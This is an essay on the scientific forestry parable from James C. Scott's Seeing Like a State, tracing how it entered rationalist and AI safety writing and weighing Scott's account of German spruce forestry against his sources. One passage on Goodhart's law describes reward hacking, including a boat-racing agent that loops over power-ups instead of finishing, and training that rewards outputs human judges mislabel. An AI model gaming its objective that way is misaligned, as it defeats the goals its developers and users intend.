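# How the scientific forestry parable entered AI safety and rationalist discourse

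## What is the scientific forestry story, and who retells it?

Scientific forestry was the use of measurement and planning to get a steady income from a forest's timber. Officials and foresters developed it mainly in Prussia and Saxony between about 1765 and 1800. They counted trees, estimated the wood in them, and scheduled planting and felling. In 1998 the American political scientist James C. Scott opened his book *Seeing Like a State* with an account of their work, as a small example of how governments simplify things in order to control them. Bloggers picked up the example and shortened it. It now appears, often in a paragraph or less, in writing about software and management, in the rationalist community (the writers and readers around the forum LessWrong and the blogs of Scott Alexander), and in arguments about AI safety.

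The story now goes roughly like this. In the eighteenth century, German rulers wanted more money from their forests, which were a jumble of species and ages that no official could count. Their foresters cleared the old woods and planted straight, evenly spaced rows of Norway spruce, the tree that gave the most timber in the least time. The first crop was a great success, and other countries copied the method. But the foresters cared only about timber yield and had got rid of everything else, including the game and medicinal herbs that nearby villagers lived on. Pests and disease spread easily among the identical trees, the soil wore out, and the next crop of spruce came up stunted.

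This common version combines several tellings, and its accuracy as history is not yet established. Parts of it may be true of some forests but not others, and its popularity is not evidence either way.

### The tellers and their readers

Scott, who died in July 2024 at the age of 87, spent his career studying peasants and the states that tax them. He taught political science at Yale, and Shelf Awareness' *Obituary Note* (2024) records that he also taught in its anthropology department and its school of forestry and environmental studies. Political Science Now's *Renowned Sterling Professor Emeritus of Political Science James C. Scott Dies* adds that he directed Yale's Agrarian Studies Program and that his *Weapons of the Weak* (1985), a study of peasant resistance, came out of fieldwork in a Malaysian village. He came to his theme by asking why states keep trying to settle nomads and other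 people who move around, and he concluded that officials wanted a population they could tax, conscript and keep from rebelling. German spruce forestry was far from his usual subjects, but it gave him an example of the same process applied to trees.

His books sold well outside universities, and reviewers had to summarize them. The New Republic's *More is Less* covers scientific forestry in one clause, as a nineteenth-century movement "which tended to destroy forests", in a list that also includes Esperanto, Lenin, Tanzanian resettlement and the planned city of Brasília.

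Venkatesh Rao reached a smaller and more technical audience. He started his blog Ribbonfarm in July 2007, and four years later he put its following at 3,000 to 3,300 feed subscribers. In July 2010 he published *A Big Little Idea Called Legibility* there. The essay introduces Scott's book, gives the forest a single paragraph, and describes the damage only as inevitable "catastrophes". Rao wrote with programmers in mind. In an aside to "the technologists among you", he compared Scott's planners to believers in waterfall planning, the practice of designing a whole software project in advance and then building it in fixed stages. He also said that companies and private lives interested him more than governments did, so by 2010 the forest story was already starting to move beyond the history of the state.

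Scott Alexander is a psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex and later replaced it with Astral Codex Ten. According to a short history of LessWrong on the EA Forum, he became a regular contributor soon after the site's founding and left to start his own blog around 2013. The EA Forum is the discussion site of the effective altruism movement (people who try to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time). Alexander reviewed James C. Scott's book on 16 March 2017. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* is the closest single text to the common version of the story, and its humour probably helped it spread. It starts with the forest, then moves to cities, collective farms and African resettlement villages. In each case, modern rationalists propose "a better idea" that involves an evenly spaced rectangular grid. Someone later re-posted the review's opening and closing sections,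 including the forest story, on the EA Forum.

LessWrong is an online forum for people who want to reason better. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, founded it in 2009 and seeded it with his own essays. Its welcome page lists Alexander's collected writings among the top things to read. According to the same page, many members decided years ago that AI would matter enormously for the future of humanity. The site's new user's guide describes AI as one of the most important topics for humanity, or the most important. Alexander's review therefore reached readers who already had a particular fear about AI, and the forestry story fit that fear.

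### The vocabulary

Legibility is Scott's word for how easily an outside authority can read, count and control a place or a population. Surnames are one example. In a medieval village, one neighbour might call a man John Smith because he was the blacksmith, while another called him John Underhill because of where he lived. This was a problem for the tax collector, though not for the neighbours. A permanent surname let a stranger with a list find John, even though it told the villagers nothing new. Legibility is not a failure in itself. Rao gives the example of standard time zones, which overrode local clocks but also made the railways workable.

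High modernism is Scott's name for an overconfident faith in redesigning society and nature on scientific principles. The usual example is a city like Brasília, which planners laid out on a drawing board and which, in Rao's description, ended up with an empty centre and slums growing around the edge. Alexander calls high modernism "an aesthetic taste masquerading as a scientific philosophy". The blog post *High modernism and expert knowledge* (2010) reads Scott more carefully, taking his target to be authoritarian power rather than science itself. Rao places the heyday of high modernism in the first half of the twentieth century, more than a hundred years after the foresters began, so scientific forestry is at best a forerunner of high modernism rather than an example of it.

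Metis, a Greek word that Scott borrowed, means practical local knowledge that people gain by experience and find hard to write down. The best illustration is a kind of strike in which workers in Paris, wanting to stop work without formally stopping it, followed every written rule to the letter. As The New Republic retells it, nothing could get done, because the rulebook left out what the workers normally did to keep the place running.

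A proxy is a measurable quantity that someone uses in place of the goal they care about. Goodhart's law is the claim that a proxy stops tracking its goal once someone makes it the target. For example, eighteenth-century France taxed houses by counting their doors and windows, because bigger houses have more of them and an assessor can count them from the street. French peasants then built and altered their houses to have as few openings as possible, so the count became a less reliable guide to the size of the house. According to the passage of Scott that Alexander quotes, the damage to people's health lasted more than a century.

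LessWrong's *Goodhart's Law* page has its own stock example, a Soviet factory that made large numbers of tiny, useless shoes after managers began grading it on the number it produced. The page then applies the law to AI. Developers who train a system by trial and error must give it a score to raise, and because nobody knows how to express everything people care about as a score, they pick a proxy. The proxy only partly matches the real goal, but the system works to raise all of it, including the parts unrelated to the goal. For example, OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game and used the game's points as the score. The program learned to circle over the same three power-ups, crashing and on fire, and never finished the race.

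A boat in a video game does no harm, but LessWrong's members worry about the same mistake in a system so powerful that people cannot easily switch it off or undo what it has done. Asking people to judge the results may not help, because human approval is also a proxy. The LessWrong post *Why Agent Foundations?* gives the example of restaurant food. Food that looks good is normally good, but when cooks optimise for photographs, they produce an elaborate milkshake that is awkward to drink and has little flavour. If human judges label some bad outputs as good, training will favour those outputs too.

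### Why a forest

A forest is close to an ideal example for someone with this worry. Timber yield is a single number that anyone can imagine wanting to increase, and readers can just as easily picture what it leaves out, such as the soil, the deer and the herbs. A 2017 technology blog post with the same title as Scott's book, *Seeing Like a State*, described the forest in these terms a few months after Alexander's review. The post says the foresters removed every other variable and optimised for the yearly yield of wood. It compares them to web publishers who chase page views and end up writing dishonest headlines, and calls the forest clickbait before the internet.

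In the common version of the story, the foresters believe in their method and report their figures honestly, but the forest fails anyway. The shoe factory's managers, by contrast, presumably knew that the shoes were no good, and the peasants knew why their houses were dark. The forestry case is therefore closer to a badly specified AI system, which can go wrong without any intention to deceive.

The long delay before the damage appears is probably the story's most valuable feature for an argument about AI, because early success conceals the mistake. In Scott's account, one rotation, the full cycle from planting a stand to felling it, takes about eighty years. Spruce planted in 1800 would come down around 1880, and the next crop would not be ready until about 1960. If the trouble only shows in the second crop, the method produces good results for most of a century, and the people who chose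 it die before anyone has reason to doubt it.

Neither Rao nor Alexander mentions the good first crop, so readers who know the story only from their blogs won't know that the scheme worked at first. Alexander goes straight from the plan to "This went poorly". He says the spruces grew stunted "after a generation", which could mean a generation of trees or of people.

### From 1998 to the AI safety uses

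The main dates are few:

- 1998: Scott publishes *Seeing Like a State*.
- March 2009: Yudkowsky founds LessWrong.
- March 2010: a LessWrong contributor posts "The Importance of Goodhart's Law".
- July 2010: Rao retells the forest story on Ribbonfarm.
- March 2017: Alexander reviews Scott's book on Slate Star Codex.
- December 2017: the AI safety researcher Scott Garrabrant posts "Goodhart Taxonomy" on LessWrong, which divides the law into four kinds.
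- From 2018 on: the forest and the idea of legibility appear in LessWrong posts and AI safety arguments. Alexander's own readers keep meeting the book as well: *Seeing Like A State*, an entry in an unofficial index of Astral Codex Ten, counts seven issues that mention it between January 2021 and January 2026.

Rao's essay presents the forest as an example of legibility, not of a proxy going wrong. It never mentions Goodhart's law, which LessWrong users were already discussing four months earlier, so someone must have connected the forest to the law afterwards.

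The link between the forestry story and Goodhart's law is less obvious than it looks, because the same forest can be read in two ways. Under Goodhart's law, the foresters wanted timber, pursued a measure of it, and ended up with less. In another reading, found in Alexander's review, schemes of this kind usually failed by the humanitarian standards of the people who designed them but were "resounding successes" for the state, which wanted things it could tax and command. On that reading, the measure served its users well and harmed the villagers, which makes the forest a story about power. Which reading fits the foresters of Prussia and Saxony depends on what they wanted, what they planted and how the second crop grew, and one-paragraph retellings tend to omit those details. What changed between Scott's chapter and the version that AI safety writers now cite, and does the lesson still hold?

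## What did James C. Scott write in 1998?

Scott tells the forest story on pages 11 to 22 of *Seeing Like a State*, mostly under the heading "The State and Scientific Forestry: A Parable". He had published versions of the chapter from 1994 on, first as an occasional paper at a Canadian university. In his first endnote he says he drew most of the account from an essay by the historian Henry Lowood, and in a later one he calls his early education in forest history "admittedly limited". Whatever its historical accuracy, his account has many more qualifications than the common version.

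### The forest as one number

Scott begins with the advantage of tunnel vision before he turns to its dangers. He argues that nobody can measure or control a complicated thing without picking out a few features and ignoring the others.

Scott writes that early modern European rulers saw their forests mainly as a source of income. "Exaggerating only slightly", he says, their interest came down to one number, the revenue that the timber could yield each year. He acknowledges that rulers also wanted timber for ships and state buildings, and enough fuel for their subjects, and in an endnote he makes an exception for the deer, boars and foxes that kings liked to hunt.

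He then spends more than a page on what the number left out. People used leaves for fodder and thatch, twigs for bedding, fences and hop poles, bark and roots for medicines and tanning, and sap for resin. He quotes a seventeenth-century English book on trees that recommends elm for mills, aqueducts, coffins and chopping blocks, and its leaves as cattle feed when hay is expensive. The treasury valued an elm only as lumber or firewood. The number also left out nearly all the other plants and animals, and most of what people did in the forest besides cutting timber, such as grazing livestock, making charcoal, taking refuge and worshipping.

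In the main text, Scott says that the state typically "ignored" these uses. He partly retracts this in an endnote, where he says the historian Ramachandra Guha pointed out to him that the verb was too weak, because states usually tried to control or stamp out whatever interfered with their management of the forest. This concession matters more than its place in an endnote suggests, because better information might have helped if officials had merely failed to notice the villagers, but not if they wanted them out.

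### Nails, cones and tables

Scott places scientific forestry within cameral science, the German attempt to manage a kingdom's finances systematically. Under the crude method that scientific forestry replaced, foresters divided a forest into roughly equal plots, one for each year the trees needed to grow, and cut one plot a year. Trees that took eighty years to mature would need eighty plots, and in theory each year would bring in the same amount of wood. In practice, income varied from year to year because the maps were poor, the most valuable large trees grew unevenly across the plots, and foresters could only roughly estimate the wood in each one.

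The errors mattered more in the late eighteenth century, when officials noticed that wood was running short. Felling, some of it planned, had severely degraded many of the old woods of oak, beech, hornbeam and linden, and the regrowth was disappointing. Officials feared for their revenue and worried that peasants who needed firewood would start poaching it on a large scale. States sponsored competitions to design a more efficient woodstove. Scott's foresters therefore start with a fuel shortage and an already damaged forest, rather than a thriving ancient one.

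Scott credits Johann Gottlieb Beckmann with the first attempt at a more precise count. Several assistants walked side by side across a carefully surveyed sample plot, chosen because it seemed typical of the whole forest. They carried nails in five colours, one for each size of tree, and tagged every tree with a nail of the right colour. Each assistant started with a known number of nails of each colour, so he could work out how many trees of each size he had tagged by subtracting the nails he had left. The foresters could then scale the count up to the whole forest, assume a price for the wood, and estimate the forest's value.

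To convert a count of trees into a volume of wood, mathematicians worked from the volume of a cone, which is one third of its base area times its height. For example, a trunk with a base of 0.2 square metres and a height of 30 metres would contain about 2 cubic metres, and 140 of them would contain about 280. For each size class, the mathematicians specified the saleable wood in one standard tree, the *Normalbaum*. They checked these figures against real wood. One technique was to cut up a tree and compress the pieces. Another was to put wood in a barrel of known volume and measure how much water it took to fill the gaps.

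The results went into tables organised by tree size and age, assuming normal growing conditions. With the tables and some field tests, a forester could closely estimate how much timber a forest held, how fast it was growing and what it would yield. Scott calls this "impressive enough", and at this point in his account the forest is no worse off, because a forester could do all of it in a mixed wood without planting any spruce.

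Scott notes that foresters could in principle have used the same kind of calculation to increase the number of game animals or the area of grazing land. They calculated timber revenue because that was what their employers wanted.

### Making the forest match the tables

Scott thought the decisive step came next, when foresters began to create a forest that was easier to count and manage. They cleared the underbrush, reduced the number of species (often to one), and planted large tracts all at once in straight rows. He quotes Lowood's remark that such practices eventually turned the standard tree "from abstraction to reality". A table of averages describes a stand of same-age spruces much more accurately than a wood in which old oaks stand next to young lindens.

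In an endnote, Scott calls this a twist on the Heisenberg principle, the idea in physics that observing a thing disturbs it. Here, the foresters' observation gradually made the forest look more like their simplified picture of it. This is the part of the story that Scott most wants to use in the rest of *Seeing Like a State*, and it is easy to miss in a version that goes straight from greedy rulers to dying trees.

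Scott describes the new forest's real advantages at some length. Relatively unskilled crews could look after it by following a few written rules. Logs of similar length and width were easier to sell. Because the trees in a stand no longer differed in species or age, foresters could also run something close to an experiment and more easily see the effects of fertiliser, rainfall or weeding. From this work they learned to calculate the best year to fell a stand, when another year of growth would add less value than clearing the ground and starting again.

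Neatness then became a goal in itself. A regular, tidy forest was the visible sign of good management, and Scott compares inspecting one to reviewing troops on parade. Forest guards had to have underbrush, fallen trees and branches cleared away, partly for appearance. Scott discusses their removal again when he explains what happened to the soil.

Having described the ideal, Scott says it "could not ever be realized in practice". Hills, fires, storms, insects and disease got in the way. So did the neighbours, who went on grazing animals, poaching firewood and making charcoal in forests too large to police. The plan fell "well short" of its goal and only partly succeeded in reshaping the forest. He does say that foresters applied its principles to most large German forests through much of the nineteenth century, as rigorously as they could. But the endless identical rows that readers tend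 to remember belong to the plan. (The orderly plantation in the book's photograph is of poplars in Tuscany.)

### The first crop succeeded

According to *Seeing Like a State*, foresters first saw the Norway spruce as a restoration crop to revive overcut mixed forests, but the first rotation was so profitable that few made any effort to bring the mixed forest back. Largely coniferous forest replaced old growth that had been about three quarters broadleaf. Norway spruce or Scotch pine was the main species and often the only one.

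In Scott's version, the foresters plant a quick-growing tree to relieve a real shortage, and it is so profitable that they never stop. People usually tell the story as though the foresters decided at the start to replace natural forest with spruce plantations. The mistake Scott describes is easier to make and harder to notice while making it.

Scott calls the short-run result "a resounding success", and adds that it was "a rather long short run" given the length of a rotation. The new forests reversed the decline in the domestic wood supply, produced more uniform stands and more usable wood, raised the economic return on forest land and considerably shortened the rotation.

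Meanwhile, other countries copied the method. Gifford Pinchot, an early head of the United States forestry service, trained at a French school with a German-style curriculum, and the first forester the British hired to manage the forests of India and Burma was a German, Dietrich Brandes. Scott notes in his endnotes that German foresters disagreed about the method. Some in Germany argued for mixed woods and natural regeneration, but they lost the argument because the plantations were doing so well. In 1868 Brandes proposed community forests for India alongside the state's production forests, and British administrators vetoed the community forests. The version of German forestry that spread was therefore the one that suited officials.

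### The second crop grew worse

On pages 20 and 21, Scott says the damage became "painfully obvious" only after foresters had planted the second rotation of conifers. He quotes the German forester Richard Plochmann, who wrote that the consequences took about a century to show clearly, and that many pure stands grew excellently in the first generation but surprisingly badly in the second. With an eighty-year rotation, a century after the first planting is about twenty years into the second crop, when foresters could already see that the young trees were growing poorly.

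Plochmann estimated that over two or three generations of pure spruce, the ground typically fell by one or two site classes, the grades foresters use for land quality. He equated this with a production loss of 20 to 30 percent. That is a serious loss, but it is far from the death of a forest. Scott does add that Germans used a new term, *Waldsterben* ("forest death"), for the worst cases, though others associate the word with the air-pollution alarm of the 1980s.

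Plochmann's percentage seems to compare later spruce with earlier spruce, which had been exceptionally productive. The argument also needs a comparison with the forest the planners started with, but Scott gives no matching figure for the old mixed forest or for the degraded woods that the spruce replaced. A reader can't tell from his pages alone whether the second crop produced less timber than that forest, and it may have produced more.

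The explanation of the decline is mostly in an endnote, where Scott gives the rest of Plochmann's passage. It goes like this:

- Spruce roots are normally shallow. On land where broadleaf trees had stood, the first spruces could send their roots down the deep channels that the old roots had left.
- By the second generation the soil had become more compact. The roots stayed near the surface and reached fewer nutrients.
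- The first spruces also lived off the mild, fertile humus that the broadleaf trees had built up. Spruce could not make more of it, because its litter rots much more slowly than broadleaf litter.
- A layer of raw, acidic humus formed instead. The acids leached the soil and harmed the organisms that break litter down, so the litter rotted even more slowly and the raw humus built up faster.

Scott writes that the first crop did so well, "apparently", because it was mining soil capital that the old forest had accumulated. If that is right, the early success and the later decline had the same cause. Part of the profit from the first rotation came from depleting the soil, which the yield tables did not record.

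Scott's main text also blames foresters for clearing underbrush, dead trees and fallen wood. He writes that this reduced the insects, birds and mammals that help build soil, and that the lack of litter and woody debris left the soil thinner and poorer. Plochmann, by contrast, blamed litter that piled up without rotting. The two accounts could both be true, since needles and fallen trunks differ and foresters did not treat every stand alike, but Scott doesn't reconcile them. He traces most of the damage to "the radical simplicity of the scientific forest", while Plochmann's explanation depends heavily on spruce and its needles, which a beech monoculture would not have. Plochmann thought pine behaved in a roughly similar way to spruce.

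Plochmann supports the general case against monoculture more directly when he discusses pests. He wrote that trees in pure stands outside their natural habitat grow weaker and resist their enemies less well. Scott adds that same-age forests are more likely to blow down in a great storm, and that a single-species forest is an ideal habitat for every insect that specialises in that species. He compares a mixed forest to a merchant who sends out many ships of different designs and is therefore less likely to lose them all than a merchant who relies on one design.

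Scott describes the decline more confidently than his evidence warrants. Plochmann's figure comes from a 1968 booklet, which Scott quotes secondhand from Chris Maser's later book *The Redesigned Forest*. Scott says he confirmed the pattern with David Smith, a forestry specialist at Yale. In another endnote, he writes that three rotations would take up to two hundred years, or about six foresters' working lives, and that the results of the third rotation are not yet known for most present-day forests.

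### The villagers and the nest boxes

Scott describes the harm to the villagers in one sentence, writing that the single-species forest was "a disaster for peasants" because it deprived them of the grazing, food, raw materials and medicines that the old forest had supplied. He names no village and gives no figures. The claim is somewhat at odds with his statement, earlier on the same page, that people living nearby went on grazing their animals and gathering wood. They could probably still enter the forest but found less worth taking.

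The villagers lost their pasture and medicines when the new forest replaced the old one, during the profitable first rotation. The treasury's losses came much later. A retelling that presents both losses as simultaneous results of one mistake leaves out the decades in which the scheme benefited the people who ran it while harming those who lived next to it.

German foresters were also among the first to notice the ecological damage and try to undo it, work they called "forest hygiene". They put up boxes for woodpeckers, owls and other birds that had nested in hollow trees. They raised ant colonies and placed them in the forest, where local schoolchildren tended the nests, and they reintroduced several species of spider. Scott's source is Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*, the 1962 book about pesticides, and he notes that Carson praised these efforts because they offered an alternative to spraying.

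Scott is more critical. The foresters were trying to build what he calls a "virtual ecology" around a crop that was still a single species of conifer, and the results were mixed. His complaint is reasonable, but the episode is also evidence that the foresters could consider more than timber yield once they had a reason to, even though they were slow to do so and wouldn't give up the spruce.

### What the parable is for

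Scott introduces the history of forestry as important in its own right, but says he is using it "as a metaphor" for how powerful institutions with narrow interests come to know things and change them. He names both state bureaucracies and large commercial firms as examples, and later says that state and commercial logic were virtually the same in the forest. In the introduction to *Seeing Like a State*, he says he is not arguing for unrestrained markets, since capitalism also produces grids and uniformity wherever they are profitable.

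The moral of Scott's forestry story is that it is dangerous to break up a complex and poorly understood system to get one valuable thing out of it. At the end of the second chapter, he makes what he calls an "analogous" claim about people, that modern states try to create a population with the standard features that officials find easiest to count and manage. He returns to the forest when he discusses farming, where he says that the logic is almost exactly the same and that simplified agriculture came first and served as the foresters' model.

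Scott also says the comparison fails in one respect, because trees, unlike taxpayers, "were not political actors". Subjects who disliked a tax could run away, hide their income or revolt, so an official had to guess what they would put up with as well as what they could pay.

Much of the book is about metis, or practical knowledge, but the forest parable doesn't show that anyone had the knowledge the planners lacked. Scott says that the villagers used the forest in many ways, but he never claims that they understood what spruce would do to the soil.

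In the last chapter, Scott advises planners to take small steps and watch the results, prefer reversible changes, allow for surprises, and assume that people who join a project later will find ways to improve it. The forest is a hard case for the advice about small steps, because a trial plot of spruce would have looked like a success for the rest of the forester's life.

### The four conditions for disaster

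Scott does not think that simplification is enough to cause a catastrophe. In the introduction, he argues that the worst episodes of state planning needed four things together:

1. An administrative ordering of nature and society, which makes large-scale intervention possible.
2. A high-modernist ideology, which makes people want to redesign a whole society.
3. An authoritarian state that is willing and able to use force to carry out the design.
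4. A civil society too weak to resist.

Scott writes that all four are necessary "for a full-fledged disaster". The third chapter lists only three, folding administrative ordering into high modernism, and *High modernism and expert knowledge* quotes that list. The difference matters for the forest because the longer list separates the ordinary tools of government from the ideology. Scott calls these tools "unremarkable" by themselves and says they are as vital to welfare and freedom as to a despot's plans.

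Scott's starkest example is a map that the Amsterdam statistics office produced in May 1941, under Nazi occupation, with one dot for every ten Jews. It helped the Nazis round up the city's Jewish population. The map enabled the state to find these people, but the murderous purpose came from the Nazis. Scott comments that officials could in principle have used the same information to feed them.

Scientific forestry meets the condition of administrative ordering, as Scott says, but the other three conditions are doubtful. Scott dates high modernism only from about 1830. The rulers of Prussia and Saxony were not democrats, but he describes the eighteenth-century European state as still largely a machine for extracting revenue, without the power for more intrusive experiments. Peasants also kept poaching firewood, so they had not lost the ability to resist.

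By Scott's own test, then, the forest is not a full-fledged disaster, and a 20 to 30 percent loss of timber doesn't look like one. The forest lets him show how the first ingredient works without the other three. The mass deaths in his book come in later chapters, from cases such as Soviet collectivization and China's Great Leap Forward, so the forest by itself doesn't support a warning of catastrophe.

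### Eight elements for comparing versions

A full retelling of Scott's account would include all of these:

1. Fiscal motive: rulers want a steady income from timber, at a time when wood is running short.
2. Measurement: foresters count a sample of trees and use standard trees and tables to estimate the yield.
3. Remaking the forest: they replant it so that it resembles the tables.
4. First-rotation success: the new forest reverses the decline in wood supply and makes a great deal of money.
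5. Delayed decline and its cause: after about a century the second crop grows worse, because the first one has used up fertility that the old forest had stored.
6. Villagers' losses: peasants lose grazing, food, materials and medicines while the treasury is still doing well.
7. Attempted repair: foresters bring back birds, ants and spiders but keep the single-species crop.
8. Stated limits: the old forest was already degraded, spruce began as a restoration crop, nobody fully carried out the plan, and Scott is using the case as a metaphor.

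## How much of Scott's account does the historical record support?

Scott built the parable mostly from two people's work. His account of the counting, the tables and the plans comes from the historian Henry Lowood, who had read the early foresters' own manuals closely. His account of the second crop's failure comes from the Bavarian forester Richard Plochmann, who was repeating what he took to be common knowledge in his profession. The second half of the story is therefore much less well supported than the first.

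### Counting and planning

Lowood's chapter "The Calculating Forester", in *The Quantifying Spirit in the 18th Century* (eds. Frängsmyr, Heilbron and Rider, 1990), supports nearly everything Scott says about measurement. Even under Frederick the Great, forestry posts in Prussia were comfortable jobs for retired soldiers, and few foresters had any training. From the 1760s, officials who had studied state finance at university began to replace rules of thumb with calculations of wood volume.

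The foresters worked hard to get accurate numbers. Carl Christoph Oettelt, a surveyor, chopped up stacked firewood to see how much of the stack was wood, and found that a pile of about 110 cubic feet contained 14 to 18 cubic feet of air. A forester who counted the whole pile as wood would overstate the amount of wood by 15 to 20 percent. Heinrich Cotta, who ran one of the leading forestry schools, didn't trust formulas that treated trees as cones, because real trees have branches and bends. He preferred to train foresters to judge a tree by eye with the help of tables, and thought the only certain method was to cut the tree up and measure it.

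In Scott's account, Johann Gottlieb Beckmann's assistants use coloured nails to tag the trees on one sample plot, and the forester scales up the result, whereas in Lowood's they walk through the forest and tag every tree they pass. Sampling came from the mathematically trained foresters who followed, and Lowood presents it as a break with Beckmann, who had learned from experience and not from education. Scott may have taken the sample plot from another source. But Beckmann is a poor symbol of abstract planning, because he wanted his assistants to look at each tree.

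A bigger problem is the date of the monocultures. Lowood lists "minimum diversity" as one of three principles of the new forestry, but he mostly uses the term for how foresters kept their records, not for planting a single species. They sorted trees into size and age classes, took averages from sample plots, and assumed that individual differences would cancel out in a large total. Lowood does mention "reconstructing the forest" to make the assessors' work easier, but he gives the monocultures only a few sentences, in an epilogue about the nineteenth century. He therefore offers little evidence of what foresters planted, though his evidence of how they calculated is strong.

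Scott slightly changes the meaning of Lowood's epilogue when he quotes it. He writes that "these management practices", meaning the clearing and planting he has just described, produced the forests of a single species and age. Lowood writes that the tradition of German forestry science produced them in the nineteenth century, "as cameralism gave way to economic liberalism", a clause Scott leaves out. Scott also changes Lowood's "an archetype" to "the archetype". If the monocultures spread while free-market ideas were replacing the old princely management, they are weak evidence against the state in particular. This objection applies less to Scott, who says that state and commercial logic coincided in the forest, than to anyone who retells the story with bureaucrats as the only culprits.

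Scott also leaves out a sentence about Cotta's example forest, where the plan turned an irregular patchwork into a chessboard over several decades. The squares simplified the paperwork, but they also let foresters order the cutting so that older stands sheltered younger ones from the prevailing wind. At least some of the tidiness that Scott treats as aesthetic therefore had a practical purpose in the forest.

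### The woods before the spruce

Lowood contradicts the many retellings that start with foresters clearing a wild or natural forest. He writes that German woods were at their worst just when the reforms began, after the Seven Years' War of 1756 to 1763. Surveyors in the Palatinate between 1767 and 1776 reported places so ruined that "hardly a single bird can fly from tree to tree". Ironworks, glassmakers, shipbuilders and tanners had drawn on the woods, farmers had grazed animals there, and some foresters were already cutting the woods in yearly plots. Franz Heske, a forester who admired the German system, likewise wrote in 1938 that it had started from "depleted, abused woods".

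Scott is partly to blame for the mistake. Early in *Seeing Like a State*, he says that felling had severely degraded many of the old forests, but five pages later he describes the spruce as replacing "diverse old-growth forests" and doesn't mention their condition. A reader who remembers only the second passage will picture nearly untouched forest.

It's safe to say that the old woods were heavily used and often in bad shape, but it's less certain that Germany was about to run out of wood. Lowood writes of a "specter" of shortages and a "fear" of crisis, and he relies largely on officials and foresters who were asking for more control over the woods. Rising wood prices give their fear some support, but nobody could have measured the shortage across Germany because the reformers were still developing methods for measuring a forest.

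### Maximum yield or sustained yield

The foresters wanted a large but steady supply of timber, although another common claim is that they wanted as much as they could get. Georg Hartig, one of the founders of the discipline, said the aim was to "always deliver the greatest possible constant volume of wood". If a forest grows by 1,000 cubic metres a year, a forester who cuts 3,000 this year makes more money now but reduces the stock that produces future growth. Under Hartig's rule, he may cut only what the forest can go on supplying every year.

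These foresters also looked further ahead than nearly anyone else in government. Lowood reproduces a table in which Hartig extended his plan into the twenty-first century. Johann Matthäus Bechstein told students entering his forestry school in 1801 that a forester must be able to calculate more than one or two generations ahead. Scott quotes Hartig's rule and italicizes "constant", yet he later blames scientific forestry for its "relatively short time horizon", which is a strange criticism of people who planned several generations ahead.

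The foresters knew that their forecasts were uncertain. Cotta asked how anyone could predict outcomes that depend on "a thousand accidental events", and Johann Hossfeld included fires and pests in his calculations as disturbances to the forest's balance. The forecasts were probably weakest in their treatment of soil. Foresters predicted growth by extrapolating from sample plots and grading the soil as good, average or bad. Such a forecast will be wrong if the trees change the grade of the soil, as Plochmann thought spruce did.

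The claim about maximum yield is truer of some later foresters. By the middle of the nineteenth century, German writers had worked out how to value forest land as an investment, with interest charged on the money tied up in the trees. Martin Faustmann published his formula for this in 1849, and it is still used. At 3 percent interest, a harvest due in 100 years is worth only about a nineteenth of its price today. If costs are ignored, losing a quarter of every harvest after the first would reduce the plantation's present value by only about 1 percent. A forester who reasoned this way could have planted spruce even if he knew about the decline.

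So the claim is wrong about the founders and at best half right about their successors. According to Lowood, even the critics of monoculture still treated sustained yield as sacrosanct.

### The decline in the second crop

Plochmann was a forester himself. According to *An Interview with Richard P. Plochmann* (Maunder and Mason, 1969), he had studied forestry at Munich, worked in a Canadian logging camp, joined the university's staff and then moved into the forest service. Scott's quotation goes back to Plochmann's *Forestry in the Federal Republic of Germany* (1968), which the forestry school at Oregon State University published. It covers the whole country in 52 pages, including a two-page bibliography.

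In the passage Scott quotes, Plochmann calls the decline over two or three generations of pure spruce "a well known and frequently observed fact", but he doesn't say which forests he means or who measured the loss of 20 to 30 percent. His statement is an experienced forester's summary and deserves some weight, but a reader of Scott cannot trace the number to any measured stand. Retellings should not present it as the amount by which German timber yields fell.

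Scott also misunderstood site classes. In a bracketed note inside the quotation, he explains them as grades of "the quality of timber", but they grade the land. Foresters commonly determine the class from the height trees reach by a standard age, such as 100 years, and often use five classes, with the first as the best. A fall of one class therefore means that trees are shorter than their predecessors were at the same age, but it doesn't measure the quality of their wood.

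The timing is also a bit odd. In the interview, Plochmann said that German spruce and pine had rotations of about 80 to 120 years. Even with 80-year rotations, the third crop on land first planted with spruce in 1800 would have been only eight years old when his booklet came out. Few stands could have shown a decline over three full generations unless foresters had planted spruce earlier or felled it younger. Both are possible, but his claim about the third generation probably relies on a small number of cases or on very young trees.

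Even where someone did measure a decline, it is hard to know what caused it. *Growth dynamics in a changing environment* lists grazing, litter raking, felling methods, choice of species, fertiliser and air pollution among the human influences on forest growth. Litter raking, in which farmers took fallen leaves and needles from the forest floor, removes nutrients from the soil, so heavy raking could produce a poor second crop that looks like the result of planting spruce twice. In that case, some of the damage would come from a traditional village use of the forest, which is close to the opposite of the parable's lesson.

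The best test would compare spruce planted in the same years on similar neighbouring plots, some that had previously grown spruce and others that had grown broadleaf trees. Both crops would then have had the same weather and air. Comparing one century's trees with the next century's can't separate the effect of the spruce from everything else that changed.

In at least one region, southern Bavaria, forest researchers later reported that site classes in spruce stands had improved rather than declined. This doesn't refute Plochmann, because spruce might still have been harming the soil while other changes, such as nitrogen from pollution or an end to litter raking, could have more than made up for it. But it does rule out the simple claim that each crop of spruce must be worse than the last.

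Foresters were divided about the results long before Scott. Lowood writes that strict reliance on monocultures largely caused the "natural devastations" that turned some Germans against mathematical forestry, and that Karl Gayer and others were calling for a return "back to nature" by the end of the nineteenth century. Lowood also quotes Heske, who in 1938 praised a century of German management for its "steadily increasing yields". Heske was recommending the system to American foresters, so he had a reason to describe it favorably.

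Scott presents only Plochmann's view, but Heske and Plochmann could both have been right. In a hypothetical case, a degraded wood yields 4 units of timber a year, the first spruce crop yields 10, and the second yields 7.5. The second crop yields 25 percent less than the first, as Plochmann would have it, but still almost twice as much as the degraded wood.

Plochmann's view of monoculture was also less general than Scott makes it seem. In the lines that Scott quotes, Plochmann calls a loss of natural balance "typical of all pure plantations". Yet in the interview he recommended planting Douglas fir, an American tree, in large pure stands in Germany. German foresters had planted it in small groups among beech, spruce or pine, so that an unknown disease could not destroy a whole stand. The groups outgrew their neighbours, stuck out of the forest "like little towers or chimneys", and blew down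 in storms. Plochmann called the technique "a completely wrong line of approach", because Douglas fir naturally grows in large pure stands after fires.

His advice depended on the species, at least by 1969, and he wanted foresters to mix Japanese larch with beech to protect the soil. The Douglas fir case fits poorly with Scott's comparison of a mixed forest to a merchant's varied fleet, because the foresters had spread their risks on purpose, which was why the storms could knock the trees down.

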